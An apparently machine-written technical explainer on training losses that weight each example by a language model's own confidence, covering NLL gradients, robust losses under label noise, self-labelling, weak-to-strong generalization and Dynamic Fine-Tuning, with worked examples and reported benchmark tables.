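# Training losses weighted by the model's own confidence

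## How a training example changes a language model

A language model learns through small numerical adjustments, one for each training example. The size of each adjustment depends on the training objective, the formula that scores the model's output against the example. Some objectives weight each example according to the probability the model already assigns to it. Such an objective may give improbable examples almost no weight, on the theory that they are probably bad, or the most weight, on the theory that the model can learn the most from them. The choice matters most late in training, when the model has a lot of knowledge that bad examples can damage and some errors that good examples should correct.

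### From scores to probabilities

A large language model works on tokens, which are words or pieces of words. Given some text (the context), it computes a score for every token in its vocabulary. These scores are the logits. They can be any real number, and a function known as softmax turns them into probabilities by exponentiating each one and dividing by the total:

pᵢ = exp(zᵢ) / Σₖ exp(zₖ)

*Speech and Language Processing* (Jurafsky and Martin, 2026) shows how logits become probabilities, using a vocabulary of four words. After "So long and thanks for", the logits for "all", "the", "your" and "that" are 1.2, 0.9, 0.1 and −0.5, which give probabilities of 0.44, 0.33, 0.15 and 0.08. Because the probabilities always sum to one, raising one token's probability lowers the combined probability of the others.

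Developers usually train a model in three stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict the next token in a very large body of text. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) trains it on the same task with a much smaller set of instructions and example answers. Preference training then uses pairs of answers in which one is marked as better. The "starting model" is the model before the stage being discussed.

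Pretraining and SFT normally use the same loss, the negative log-likelihood (NLL). If p is the probability the model gives to the example's next token (the target), the loss is −ln p. It is zero when p is 1, about 0.69 when p is 0.5, and 4.61 when p is 0.01. The model predicts each token from the example's earlier tokens, even where it would have generated different ones, so each token in an answer has its own target probability and its own loss.

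### The push on each token

Training lowers the loss by gradient descent: compute how the loss would change if each number in the model rose slightly, then move each number the other way. For the logits the calculation is short. Write z for the target's logit and S for the softmax total, so that p = exp(z)/S. Then

loss = −ln p = −z + ln S

The derivative of −z with respect to z is −1, and the derivative of ln S is exp(z)/S, which is p, so the gradient on the target logit is p − 1. For any other token k, only the ln S term depends on the token's logit, and the gradient is pₖ. Gradient descent moves each logit against its gradient, so the target's logit rises in proportion to 1 − p and every other logit falls in proportion to that token's probability. *Learning Dynamics of Deep Learning*, a 2025 study, describes this update as a force pointing from the model's prediction towards the example.

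Suppose each city name is one token and, after "The capital of Australia is", the model gives a probability of 0.90 to "Canberra", 0.09 to "Sydney" and 0.01 to "Melbourne". How a training example changes these probabilities depends on which city it contains.

| Target | Loss | Push on "Canberra" | Push on "Sydney" | Push on "Melbourne" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra (p = 0.90) | 0.11 | +0.10 | −0.09 | −0.01 |
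| Sydney (p = 0.09) | 2.41 | −0.90 | +0.91 | −0.01 |
| Melbourne (p = 0.01) | 4.61 | −0.90 | −0.09 | +0.99 |

"Melbourne" gets roughly ten times the push that "Canberra" gets, but only slightly more than "Sydney". This is because the push on a logit can never exceed 1, although the loss grows without limit as p falls.

Suppose one step moved the logits by exactly these amounts. If the target were "Canberra", the probability of "Canberra" would rise from 0.90 to about 0.92. If the target were "Melbourne", "Canberra" would fall to 0.77 and "Melbourne" would rise to 0.06. "Sydney", which isn't in the example, would rise from 0.09 to 0.17 because "Canberra" had become less likely.

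So ordinary training is already confidence-weighted in effect, since its updates are strongest where the model gives the target the lowest probability. *Rethinking Token Reweighting for SFT* (Li, He and colleagues, 2026) attributes both the effectiveness and the fragility of SFT to this property.

A training step changes the logits by changing the network's parameters. *ProFit* (Liu, Wu and colleagues, 2026) proves that, under an assumption about the network's local behaviour, the size of the parameter gradient is at least some constant times 1 − p, where p is the probability the model gives the token. This is only a lower bound, so an unlikely token may still change the parameters less than a likely one.

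### Why a hard push can be costly

A language model uses the same parameters in every context, so a change that fits one example can make its output worse in others. Catastrophic forgetting is the loss of existing abilities through training on something new. *(How) Learning Rates Regulate Catastrophic Overtraining* (2026) treats it as the main reason the usual sequence of training stages rarely works as cleanly as intended.

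Kaplan, Gekhman and colleagues (2026), in *Why Fine-Tuning Encourages Hallucinations and How to Fix It*, isolated one cause. They fine-tuned a small open model, Qwen 2.5-1.5B, on 8,000 facts that it already answered reliably and 8,000 that it never got right, then tested it on other facts from the reliable group. Accuracy peaked at 93% within the first pass or two through the data, then fell by about 15 points as the model learned the new facts. When the researchers left the new facts out, accuracy stayed stable. The damage depended on the overlap between new material and old, and sheer quantity did not seem to be the cause. Invented facts about entities with realistic names did more damage as their number rose, while facts about random identifier strings did almost none, even at a million of them.

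### Weights on tokens, examples and pairs

A training objective can change how strongly an example affects the model by multiplying the ordinary gradient by a weight w. The gradient on the target logit is then w(p − 1), where p is the probability the model assigns to the target token. Plain SFT always uses w = 1. A weight of zero removes the example's influence, and a positive weight can change the size of the gradient but not its direction.

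Weighting a single token has a different effect from weighting the whole example. In a three-token answer with target probabilities of 0.90, 0.80 and 0.01, the pushes on the targets are 0.10, 0.20 and 0.99, so the last token supplies about three quarters of the total. Applying a weight of 0.1 to that token alone cuts its push to about 0.10 and leaves the others unchanged. Applying the same weight to the whole example shrinks all three pushes by the same factor, so the last token still supplies about three quarters of the total. Weighting whole examples is therefore useful when the source of an answer is in doubt, but it does little about one bad word in a good answer.

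In preference training, each example is a pair of answers, one preferred and one rejected. The same weight scales both the update that raises the preferred answer's probability and the update that lowers the rejected answer's, so confidence here means how the model rates one answer relative to the other, rather than the probability of a single answer.

### Measures of what the model already favours

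The prior is the set of probabilities that the starting model gives to possible outputs before it sees the new training data. Its strength can be roughly gauged by the average target probability on the training set. *Beyond Log Likelihood* (Li, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) reports an average of 0.81 for mathematics with the model Qwen2.5-Math-7B, about 0.50 for medical reasoning, and about 0.01 for puzzles built on lettering drawn with typed characters. Strictly, this average measures how well the model agrees with the dataset, so it would also be high if the two shared a misconception.

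Probabilities change during training, so a method must specify which model's probabilities it uses. A reference model is a frozen copy used as a fixed point of comparison. It is often the starting model, but Kaplan and colleagues, in a method for limiting forgetting, froze theirs after one pass through facts that the model already had.

Target probability concerns a single token. Entropy describes how spread out the whole distribution is:

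H = −Σₖ pₖ ln pₖ

For the three cities this gives 0.095 + 0.217 + 0.046, or about 0.36. Three equally likely cities would give 1.10. Entropy is the same whichever city the example contains, so it adds information that the target's probability alone doesn't give. For example, a target at 0.01 may compete with another token at 0.90, or it may be one of a hundred tokens at 0.01 each, with an entropy of 4.61. NLL raises the target's logit by 0.99 in both cases. In the first case, nearly all of the corresponding decrease falls on the logit of the token at 0.90, while in the second it is spread evenly over the other 99 tokens.

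Neither quantity measures calibration, which is how closely a model's confidence matches how often it is right. Under the standard definition, given in *SupportCal* (2026), a perfectly calibrated model is right on a fraction γ of the answers to which it assigns confidence γ. If a model assigns 0.90 to each of 100 answers and 90 are right, it is calibrated at that level. If only 70 are right, the gap is 20 points. The usual summary, expected calibration error, is the average gap across confidence bands, weighted by the number of answers in each band. If the model with the 20-point gap also assigns 0.60 to another 100 answers and 60 are right, its expected calibration error is 10 points.

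Calibration varies with the stage of training. *Trained on Tokens, Calibrated on Concepts* (2025) compared three versions of the open model Mistral-7B on mathematics problems. The pretrained and SFT versions were better calibrated than one further trained with direct preference optimization, a common form of preference training. *Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* (2026) cites earlier work with the same general pattern of good calibration after pretraining and worse calibration after later stages. This suggests that a model's confidence is more trustworthy just after pretraining than later in training, although the Mistral study also found that pretrained models were underconfident when they reasoned at length before answering.

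### Four reasons for an unlikely target

Suppose a training token has a target probability of 0.01. At least four situations could produce that number.

**The label is wrong.** The example gives Melbourne as Australia's capital, so training should not push the model towards that answer at all. Wrong labels are not rare. *X-Coder* (2026), which trains models for competitive programming on synthetic tasks, checked 150 of those tasks by hand and found that 12.7% of the reference solutions were incorrect.

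**The wording is one of many good ones.** *Filtered Reasoning Score* (2026) found that openers such as "Okay" and "Alright" were among the most frequent low-probability tokens in models' reasoning. Liu and colleagues had Google's Gemini-3-Pro sort the tokens of reference answers into essential and interchangeable, and found that interchangeable tokens dominated the low-probability range. An ordinary update does some harm here because it makes every acceptable alternative less likely, along with the bad ones. A smaller update is enough unless the developer wants that exact style.

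**The fact is new to the model.** The model gives it a low probability because no pretraining text contained it. The example should get a strong update, probably a repeated one, because *Does Fine-Tuning LLMs on New Knowledge Encourage Hallucinations?* (2024) found that models learn such examples slowly. It also found that once models had learned them, they gave more false answers about things they had known before, so a strong update can do harm even when the example is correct.

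**The model is confidently wrong.** It gives "Sydney" a probability of 0.90 and "Canberra", the correct answer in the example, 0.01. This case needs the largest update, because the correct token has to overtake one the model strongly prefers. Even unweighted SFT sometimes fails to achieve this. In *Why Supervised Fine-Tuning Fails to Learn*, Xue, Wang and colleagues (2026) retested models on their own training examples, recast as multiple-choice questions, and found that on average 15.3% remained unlearned after training had converged. Conflict with pretraining knowledge was one of five causes they identified, along with others such as missing background knowledge and inconsistent data. Different causes needed different remedies.

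*Entropy-Adaptive Fine-Tuning* (Diao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) uses the term "confident conflicts" for training tokens that the model gives low probability because it strongly favours something else (its prediction has low entropy). In the paper's example, the model favours "ball" where the training data have "truncated icosahedron". Both descriptions can be true of the same object, so a confident conflict need not be a factual contradiction.

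The target probability, and therefore the NLL push of 0.99, can be the same in all these situations, even though the appropriate push ranges from nothing to the maximum. Shrinking the push for every unlikely token does not solve this. Xie, Ban and colleagues (2026) observe in *A Unifying Lens on Supervised Fine-Tuning Through Target Distribution Design* that a weight that falls with the target probability treats a doubtful label and missing knowledge alike. Entropy can help to pick out new facts, where the model often has no clear favourite, but it cannot separate a wrong label from a confident error. For example, the label "Melbourne" when the model favours Canberra can have the same target probability and entropy as the label "Canberra" when the model favours Sydney, although only the second label is correct.

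Even good calibration isn't enough to decide whether to trust the model or the label when they disagree, because disagreements are not a random sample of the model's answers. Suppose a calibrated model answers 1,000 questions with 90% confidence, so that it gets 900 right, and 10% of the labels are wrong, independently of the model's errors. The model is right and the label wrong on 90 questions, and the reverse is true on another 90. Leaving aside the few questions where both are wrong, the model is right in only half of its disagreements with the labels, despite its 90% confidence. If 1% of the labels are wrong, the counts are 9 and 99, and the model is right in about one disagreement in twelve. If 30% are wrong, the counts are 270 and 70, and it is right in about four in five. The same confidence can therefore justify giving a disputed label a low weight or a high one, depending on how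 often the training labels are wrong.

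## When the label may be wrong: robust losses and weak teachers

The right weight for a disputed label depends on how often labels are wrong and how low a probability the model assigns to this one. A short calculation combining the two is probably the best argument for trusting the starting model over the training data.

### How unlikely a label must be before it is suspect

Suppose a fraction e of the labels are bad, and a bad label is equally likely to be any of K answers. Suppose too that the model is calibrated and gives some answer a probability p. That answer can then turn up as the label in two ways. It can be the true answer, correctly recorded, which has probability (1 − e)p, or it can be a bad label that happened to land there, which has probability e/K. The chance that the label is clean is therefore

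(1 − e)p / ((1 − e)p + e/K)

If 5% of labels are bad and there are 100 possible answers, a label to which the model gives probability 0.5 is clean with probability 0.999. The probability that the label is clean falls to 0.995 when the model gives it 0.1, to 0.66 at 0.001, and to 0.02 at 0.00001.

The chance that the label is clean barely changes until p falls to around e/K, here 0.0005, where it is about even. So the calculation supports discounting labels whose p is below that level and leaving the others almost alone. It does not support weighting labels in proportion to p, which would give the label at 0.1 a fifth of the influence of the label at 0.5, although both are almost certainly clean.

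The same formula fails badly when the model is confidently wrong. If the model strongly favours Sydney as Australia's capital and gives "Canberra" a probability of 0.00001, the formula gives the correct label a 2% chance of being clean. The formula relies on the model being calibrated, which it isn't on this question. Suppose we allow for this by assuming that on 5% of questions the model's probabilities are worthless and each of the 100 answers is equally likely to be true. A label with a model probability of 0.00001 then has a 49% chance of being clean, or 17% if this happens on only 1% of questions.

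The calculation is only an illustration, and its assumption that bad labels are spread evenly over the wrong answers is no safer. People who get Australia's capital wrong mostly say Sydney. If every bad label fell on one tempting answer, K would be 1, and a label for that answer at p = 0.1 would be clean with probability 0.66 instead of 0.995. A developer would also need to know e, which usually means checking a sample of labels by hand.

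### Losses that tolerate random errors

Much of the early work on this problem came from image classification, where cheap labels from crowd workers and the web are often wrong. In *Robust Loss Functions under Label Noise for Deep Neural Networks*, Ghosh, Kumar and Sastry (2017) looked for a loss whose best solution stays the same when the labels contain random errors. They proved that a loss has this property if, for any prediction, its values under all possible labels add up to the same constant, C.

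The proof is short. Let there be n classes, and let a fraction e of the labels switch to one of the other classes at random. If a model's average loss on clean labels is R, its average loss on the noisy ones is

(1 − e)R + e(C − R)/(n − 1) = eC/(n − 1) + (1 − en/(n − 1))R

The first term on the right is the same for every model. The second is R times a number that is positive when e is below (n − 1)/n, so the model with the lowest clean loss also has the lowest noisy loss. With ten classes, this holds for any noise rate under 90%.

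NLL does not meet the condition, because its sum over the classes grows without limit as a prediction becomes more confident. Mean absolute error (MAE) does meet it. MAE sums the absolute differences between the predicted probabilities and the label (1 for the labelled class, 0 for the rest), which comes to 2 − 2p for a softmax output. Its gradient on the target logit is 2p(p − 1), which is the NLL gradient multiplied by 2p. So there is a proof of robustness for a weight proportional to p, but it concerns which model is best at the end of training. It doesn't show that each label should get that weight, or that training will reach that model in reasonable time.

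Ghosh and colleagues corrupted training labels and tested on clean ones. With 60% noise on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits, NLL reached 58.9% accuracy and MAE reached 98.0%. On CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, the figures were 30.8% and 53.3%. On clean labels the two losses mostly gave similar accuracy, though MAE was about four points lower on one set of news articles. The guarantee is weaker when the errors are less random. If some classes are mislabeled more often than others, the theorem also requires that a perfect classifier exist and that no single wrong label be as common as the right one.

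Ghosh and colleagues conceded that MAE trains slowly, and Zhang and Sabuncu (2018) measured the slowdown in *Generalized Cross Entropy Loss for Training Deep Neural Networks with Noisy Labels*. On clean CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, NLL exceeded 39% accuracy after seven passes through the data, while MAE peaked at 38% in 2,000 passes. MAE starts slowly because an untrained network gives each class a probability of about 0.01, so the weight of p cuts the first gradients to about a hundredth of their size under NLL.

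Their remedy, generalized cross-entropy, has an adjustable exponent q between 0 and 1:

loss = (1 − p^q)/q

As q approaches 0, this loss becomes −ln p. At q = 1 it is 1 − p, which is MAE apart from a factor of two. The derivative with respect to p is −p^(q−1), and p changes with the target logit at a rate of p(1 − p), so the gradient on that logit is p^q(p − 1) and the weight is p^q. The table lists this weight next to the chance that a label is clean in the earlier example.

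| Label's probability | Chance it is clean | Weight at q = 0.7 | Weight at q = 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0.999 | 0.62 | 0.5 |
| 0.1 | 0.995 | 0.20 | 0.1 |
| 0.001 | 0.66 | 0.008 | 0.001 |
| 0.00001 | 0.02 | 0.0003 | 0.00001 |

Only the ratios between rows matter, since a higher learning rate can scale up all the weights together. Even at q = 0.7, the value Zhang and Sabuncu used, the label at 0.1 gets a third of the weight of the label at 0.5. They also tried a truncated version that gives no weight to labels below a cutoff, which is closer to the shape the noise calculation gives. Their cutoff of 0.5 is high, since with ten classes and 40% noise, a label is as likely to be clean as not when the model gives it a probability of about 0.07. Because most labels fall below 0.5 early in training, they began dropping examples only after 40 or 80 passes through the data.

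Generalized cross-entropy and its truncated version worked well against random label errors. With 40% of CIFAR-100 labels switched at random, they reached 61.8% and 62.6% accuracy, compared with 48.2% for NLL and 9.0% for MAE. The networks started from random parameters, so they had no prior knowledge to lose. They seem to have learned the patterns in the correctly labelled majority first. Under NLL, the average probability the network gave to the wrong labels stayed low for a while, then climbed as it memorised them. Generalized cross-entropy kept that probability much lower.

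The advantage shrank or vanished when the errors followed a pattern. Zhang and Sabuncu also swapped labels between similar classes, such as cats and dogs. With 40% noise of this kind on CIFAR-10, NLL reached 80.1% accuracy, generalized cross-entropy 76.7% and the truncated version 82.3%. They suspected that the networks had become confident in the wrong labels. A rival method, which was given the true rate at which each class was mislabeled as another, reached 88.1%. On CIFAR-100 it reached 70.8%, compared with 47.7% for the truncated loss, though it had trailed under random noise. Researchers have since applied this family of losses to language models, one token at a time. Focal loss instead shifts weight towards unlikely labels.

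### Mixing the model's own answer into the label

A robust loss reduces the influence of a doubtful label but doesn't replace the label. Reed, Lee and colleagues had earlier tried changing the label itself in *Training Deep Neural Networks on Noisy Labels with Bootstrapping* (2014). Their training target is a weighted average of the model's current prediction, with weight a, and the given label, with weight 1 − a. The soft version uses the model's full set of probabilities as the prediction, while the hard version uses only the class the model ranks first.

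For any target distribution, the gradient on a logit is the current probability minus the target probability, so training moves each probability towards its target. Suppose the model gives its preferred class probability s, and the label is a different class. Under a hard self-label, the target probability for the preferred class is a, so the negative gradient on its logit is a − s.

When a = 0.75 and the model starts with a probability of 0.90 for its preferred class, the push is −0.15, compared with −0.90 in ordinary training. The model still moves toward the disputed label, but more slowly. If it starts at 0.60, the push is +0.15, and the example makes the model more confident in its preferred class, despite the label. In both cases, repeated training on this example alone would bring the preferred class's probability to 0.75.

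With two classes, a self-label share below one half delays the model's switch to the training label. At a = 0.2, the probability of the preferred class falls towards 0.2. Once it drops below 0.5, the model's preference flips, so the self-label matches the training label and no longer counteracts it. During the delay, other examples may pull the model back. Reed and colleagues relied on this kind of consistency, expecting a wrong label to eventually conflict with what the model has learned from similar inputs.

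Reed and colleagues found that a share of 0.2 worked best for hard self-labels on handwritten digits, starting from a network that had already been trained in the ordinary way. The hard version nearly matched a method that explicitly learned the pattern of label errors, while the soft version was only slightly better than no correction. On recognising emotions from faces, hard self-labels raised accuracy from 85.3% to 86.8%. The largest gain was in detecting people in photographs, where average precision rose from 30.9% to 44.6%. The labels there were faulty mainly because annotators had not marked every person. On a broader detection task with 200 categories, the gain was half a point. They warned that too much scepticism of the labels could produce a "delusional agent".

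### A strong student with a weak teacher

Labels can also be wrong because whoever supplied them is less capable than the model being trained. In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues at OpenAI (2023) studied this case as a stand-in for people supervising systems more capable than themselves. They trained a small model, the weak teacher, on correct labels, had it label new examples, and fine-tuned a much larger model, the student, on those labels.

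They measured how much of the performance gap the student recovered. If the teacher scores 60%, and the student would score 90% with correct labels but scores 75% with the teacher's, the student has recovered half the gap. The models, from the GPT-4 family, are now several generations old, but the results still shape much of the later work. On 22 language tasks, each turned into a yes-or-no question, ordinary fine-tuning recovered more than 20% of the gap even with very weak teachers, and often more than 50% for the largest students. For predicting which chatbot answers people prefer, it recovered only about 10%.

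Burns and colleagues added an "auxiliary confidence loss", a form of hard bootstrapping, to help the student depart from its teacher's mistakes. The training target mixed the teacher's labels, which were probabilities, with the student's own yes-or-no predictions. The student's share of the target, a, rose from zero over the first fifth of training to 0.75 for the largest students and 0.5 for the others. If the teacher gave the student's preferred answer probability w, the target for that answer was a + (1 − a)w, which is 0.825 when a = 0.75 and w = 0.3. They set the cutoff for turning a student's prediction into a yes or a no separately for each batch, so that exactly half came out as yes. This guards against the student drifting to one answer for everything, but it depends on knowing how common each answer should be, and Burns and colleagues considered it practical only with a few classes.

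With the weakest teacher and the strongest student, the confidence loss raised the median share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The student copied fewer of the teacher's mistakes. In ordinary training, large students often improved at first and then got worse as they learned the teacher's errors. The confidence loss reduced this decline.

However, the method did slightly worse than ordinary fine-tuning for smaller students, and it could hurt when the teacher was nearly as strong as the student. Other methods gave the best results on chess puzzles and chatbot preferences. Generalized cross-entropy brought no improvement on the same problem. Keeping only the labels in which the teacher was most confident helped when the labels were about 60% accurate, but not when they were 70% to 80% accurate, even though the teacher's confidence was usually well calibrated.

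The type of error mattered as much as the number. In a simplified test on science questions, Burns and colleagues flipped labels at random, and the student became far more accurate than its labels. When they built an equally accurate teacher whose errors the student could easily reproduce, the student hardly improved on the teacher. They also wrote the teacher's answer into each prompt, which made copying trivial. Average recovery fell to 0.2% with ordinary training and 4.6% with the confidence loss, compared with roughly 20% and 80% on the original tasks.

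This is a serious caveat for the intended use, because a model trained on human writing may predict human mistakes very well, whereas these students had no special preparation for imitating small models. The students had probably also seen similar questions and human answers in pretraining, which would have made the right answers easier to bring out.

### When the student should override the teacher

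Results since 2025 are less favourable to using confidence as the sole criterion. In *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Lang, Huang and Li (2025) retested the confidence loss with GPT-2, a small model from 2019, as teacher and Qwen-14B as student. The tasks were science questions (SciQ), yes-or-no questions about a passage (BoolQ) and commonsense reading comprehension (CosmosQA).

| Accuracy (%) | SciQ | BoolQ | CosmosQA |
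|---|---|---|---|
| Weak teacher | 64.7 | 64.9 | 67.2 |
| Student, ordinary fine-tuning | 77.9 | 65.9 | 72.0 |
| Student, confidence loss | 82.2 | 62.2 | 73.4 |
| Student, selective method | 83.3 | 68.6 | 75.1 |
| Student trained on correct labels | 93.4 | 89.9 | 89.7 |

With a GPT-2 teacher, the confidence loss helped on SciQ, but on BoolQ the student did worse than its teacher. With a stronger teacher, Qwen-1.8B, the loss helped on BoolQ too. The loss reinforces whatever answer the student currently prefers, and that answer may often have been wrong on BoolQ with the GPT-2 teacher.

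The selective method in the table adds a separate check. Lang and colleagues trained the student to predict whether it would answer a question correctly, using other datasets with known answers. When the predicted chance of a correct answer exceeded 0.8, the student trained on its own answer. Otherwise, it trained on the teacher's label, adjusted towards the labels of similar questions. With the stronger teacher, removing the check lowered the score by about one point on BoolQ and two and a half on CosmosQA. The method still needs correct labels, although they can come from a different task.

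*Revisiting Weak-to-Strong Generalization in Theory and Practice* (2025) reports another retest, which gave the student's answer a share of only 0.2 because the confidence term was unstable in small batches. The gain was slight. A large gain would have been surprising, because with a share that small, the student keeps a preference that contradicts a firm label only if other examples support it.

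*The Capabilities and Limitations of Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) derives bounds on the student's accuracy and calibration, in which the main limits come from the weak teacher and the training objective. The analysis favours an accurate, calibrated teacher and a student that does not train on the teacher's labels for too long. Some methods therefore use the teacher's confidence instead of the student's. For example, *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (2025) describes a loss that shifts between two forms of cross-entropy depending on how far the teacher's answer is from an even split.

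In *Trust Functions*, Uzunoğlu, Zhang and Khashabi (2026) tested whether the teacher's confidence is a good way to choose labels. They compared it with a small network that takes the teacher's internal state at the end of an answer and estimates the chance that the answer is correct. They trained this network on one set of questions with known answers, then used it on others and kept the labels it rated highest.

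In one test, a teacher with one billion parameters labelled general-knowledge questions for a student with 13 billion. Training on a random selection of those labels gave the student 12% of the improvement that correct labels would have given. Choosing the labels in which the teacher was most confident gave 18%, and the trained network gave 96%. Showing the teacher five worked examples beforehand raised the confidence method to 55%, so the way confidence was measured was part of the problem. With a different teacher and student, choosing by confidence did slightly worse than choosing at random, at 83% against 87%, while the trained network reached 101%.

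In mathematics the differences were smaller. A student that scored 18.9% before training reached 26.0% with random labels, 25.6% with the most confident labels, 26.6% with the trained network and 27.4% with correct labels. The network also became less reliable when the task format changed, such as from multiple-choice questions to chess. A learned check on the labels can therefore do much better than raw confidence, but only on tasks similar to those where someone has verified the answers.

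### The target each loss implies

Xie and colleagues put robust losses and mixed labels in one framework for SFT. Every loss on a token implies a target distribution and pulls the model's probabilities at that step towards it. The gradient of cross-entropy with respect to a logit is the current probability minus the target, so the implied target for any other loss is the current probability minus that loss's gradient.

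Suppose the model gives "Sydney" 0.90, "Melbourne" 0.09 and "Canberra" 0.01, and the label is "Canberra". The implied targets are as follows.

| Objective | Target for "Canberra" | Target for "Sydney" |
|---|---|---|
| NLL | 1.00 | 0.00 |
| Generalized cross-entropy, q = 0.7 | 0.05 | 0.86 |
| Weight proportional to p (loss 1 − p) | 0.02 | 0.89 |
| Hard self-label, share 0.2 | 0.80 | 0.20 |
| Hard self-label, share 0.75 | 0.25 | 0.75 |

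The robust losses change the model very little on this confident error. Xie and colleagues prove that weighting the loss by any w between 0 and 1 is equivalent to training on a mixed target, with a share w for the label and 1 − w for the model's current probabilities. The second part contributes no gradient because the model already matches it. With a hard self-label, the training label gets the same share however low its probability, so the model corrects the error faster, but it would move towards a wrong label just as fast.

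The framework separates how much of the target goes to the label from where the rest goes. Xie and colleagues' own method, Target-SFT, gives the label a share equal to p and divides the rest according to a blend of the model's probabilities and those of a second model, the teacher. In the example, suppose the teacher gives "Canberra" 0.90 and the other two cities 0.05 each. An equal blend, which multiplies the square roots of the two models' probabilities and rescales the products to sum to one, raises the target for "Canberra" from 0.02 to 0.26. The teacher would not help if it also favoured Sydney.

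The experiments compare this method with ordinary SFT and with weighting each token's loss by p. The table gives average accuracy across several mathematics or medical benchmarks.

| Model and training data | Before training | Ordinary SFT | Weight p | Target-SFT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, NuminaMath | 15.8 | 23.9 | 37.3 | 39.5 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B, OpenR1 (mathematics) | 15.8 | 40.6 | 32.2 | 49.5 |
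| Qwen2.5-7B, medical | 48.5 | 40.4 | 47.4 | 52.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, medical | 22.6 | 47.4 | 38.6 | 47.7 |
| Llama-3.2-3B, medical | 20.9 | 33.0 | 36.5 | 37.7 |

Target-SFT did best throughout, though it had the advantage of a teacher, usually a version of the same model already trained to follow instructions. Ordinary training on the teacher's probabilities was less reliable, reaching 47.4% on OpenR1 but only 25.8% on NuminaMath.

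The weight of p prevented most of the damage that ordinary SFT did to Qwen2.5-7B's medical accuracy, but it lowered Llama-3.1-8B's by almost nine points. How well a model already knows the subject doesn't alone explain the difference, because Llama-3.2-3B started slightly lower than Llama-3.1-8B and still gained from the weight. The clearest evidence that the data matter too is in the two mathematics rows, where the same starting model gained 13 points from the weight on one dataset and lost eight on the other.

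## Scaling each token by its probability

The loss weighted by p, which helped on one mathematics dataset and hurt on another, belongs to a family of losses with one adjustable number, a. Its use has spread quickly, and *Facts Don't Speak Louder than Words* (2026), a study of training on long reasoning traces, treats it as one of two widely used SFT losses, alongside NLL. Most of the evidence for it comes from mathematics. Whether it helps elsewhere depends on what the starting model has already learned and, probably just as much, on how many of the training labels are wrong.

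### The power family

For a target token with probability p, the loss is

f(p) = (1 − p^a)/a

This is generalized cross-entropy with exponent a, except that a can exceed 1. The loss again approaches NLL as a approaches 0. At a = 1 the loss is 1 − p, which researchers usually write as −p because the constant doesn't affect training.

As before, the whole NLL update acquires a weight, here p^a. The target's logit therefore rises in proportion to p^a(1 − p), and every other logit falls in proportion to p^a times that token's own probability. (The gradient printed in *Beyond Log Likelihood*, by Li and colleagues, has the right size but the wrong sign.)

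The push is largest where its derivative, ap^(a−1) − (a + 1)p^a, equals zero, which happens at p = a/(1 + a).

| Target probability | Push under NLL | Push at a = 1 | Push at a = 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 0.0099 | about 10^−20 |
| 0.5 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.0005 |
| 0.9 | 0.10 | 0.09 | 0.035 |
| Where the push peaks | near 0 | 0.5 | 0.91 |

The ratios within a column matter more than the absolute sizes, because AdamW, the optimizer in most of these experiments, divides each update by the recent size of the gradients. A token with probability 0.01 gets ten times as much push as a token with probability 0.9 under NLL, but about a ninth as much at a = 1.

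The weight therefore slows training mainly on unlikely tokens. Suppose the vocabulary has two tokens and training updates the logits directly, in small steps with the same learning rate for both losses. Raising the target's probability from 0.01 to 0.5 takes about 19 times as many steps with −p as with NLL. Raising it from 0.5 to 0.9 takes only 1.3 times as many.

Li and colleagues call a loss prior-leaning if it puts most of its gradient on tokens above some probability threshold, and prior-averse if it puts most of it on tokens below. They don't specify the threshold, and whether a loss counts as prior-leaning also depends on the data. Suppose that, of 100 training tokens, the model gives 80 a probability of 0.95, 10 a probability of 0.5 and 10 a probability of 0.05. Under NLL, the 10 least likely tokens supply 51% of the total gradient. Under −p, they supply 7%, and the 80 most likely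 tokens supply 56%. At a = 10, almost all of the gradient comes from those 80 tokens.

A hard threshold gets a similar effect more bluntly, by applying ordinary NLL only to tokens whose probability lies in a chosen range. With a minimum probability of 0.2, a token at 0.19 has no influence, while one at 0.21 produces a gradient of magnitude 0.79 on its logit.

The choice of a also changes the probabilities that a perfectly trained model would give. Suppose a sentence has two good continuations, and the training data contain one of them 60% of the time and the other 40%. NLL is lowest when the model's probabilities are also 0.6 and 0.4. At a = 0.5 the best probabilities are 0.69 and 0.31, and when a is 1 or more, the best probability for the more common continuation is 1. *Gradients Must Earn Their Influence* (Wang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) states a theorem that the data's own frequencies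 are optimal throughout the family, but this example contradicts it. At a = 1, matching the data's frequencies gives an average loss of 0.48, while always predicting the more common continuation with certainty gives 0.40. Training with −p therefore pushes the model towards a single answer even when the data contain several.

### Dynamic Fine-Tuning

The best-known version of the −p loss came out of reinforcement learning. Wu, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *On the Generalization of SFT*, call it Dynamic Fine-Tuning (DFT) and write the loss on each token as

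loss = −sg(p) ln p

Here sg stands for "stop gradient", which means the training software treats this p as a fixed number when it computes the gradient. The gradient of ln p is 1/p times the gradient of p. The fixed p cancels the 1/p, leaving minus the gradient of p, which is also the gradient of −p. The two losses therefore produce identical updates, although their values differ.

The stop-gradient on the probability weight is essential. Without it, the loss would be −p ln p, which increases with p until p reaches about 0.37, so training would make any target token below that probability less likely.

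Wu and colleagues derived the weight by rewriting SFT as reinforcement learning, in which a model generates its own answers and training makes each answer more likely in proportion to its reward. Suppose the model samples answers and gets a reward only when one exactly matches the training example. It produces that match with probability p, so the reward must be 1/p for the average update to equal the SFT update. Wu and colleagues argue that this implicit reward explains why SFT generalizes worse than reinforcement learning, because the reward becomes very large when p is small, making training unstable and prone to overfitting. Multiplying the update by p makes the reward 1 for every match.

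They tested the method by fine-tuning five models on 100,000 worked solutions from NuminaMath, a collection of mathematics problems. The table gives average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks, with 16 sampled answers per problem.

| Model | Before training (%) | SFT (%) | DFT (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-3B | 1.2 | 3.2 | 4.7 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.0 | 6.3 | 11.0 |
| DeepSeekMath-7B | 2.6 | 9.8 | 18.2 |
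| Qwen2.5-Math-1.5B | 15.9 | 18.0 | 31.6 |
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B | 21.3 | 23.6 | 37.2 |

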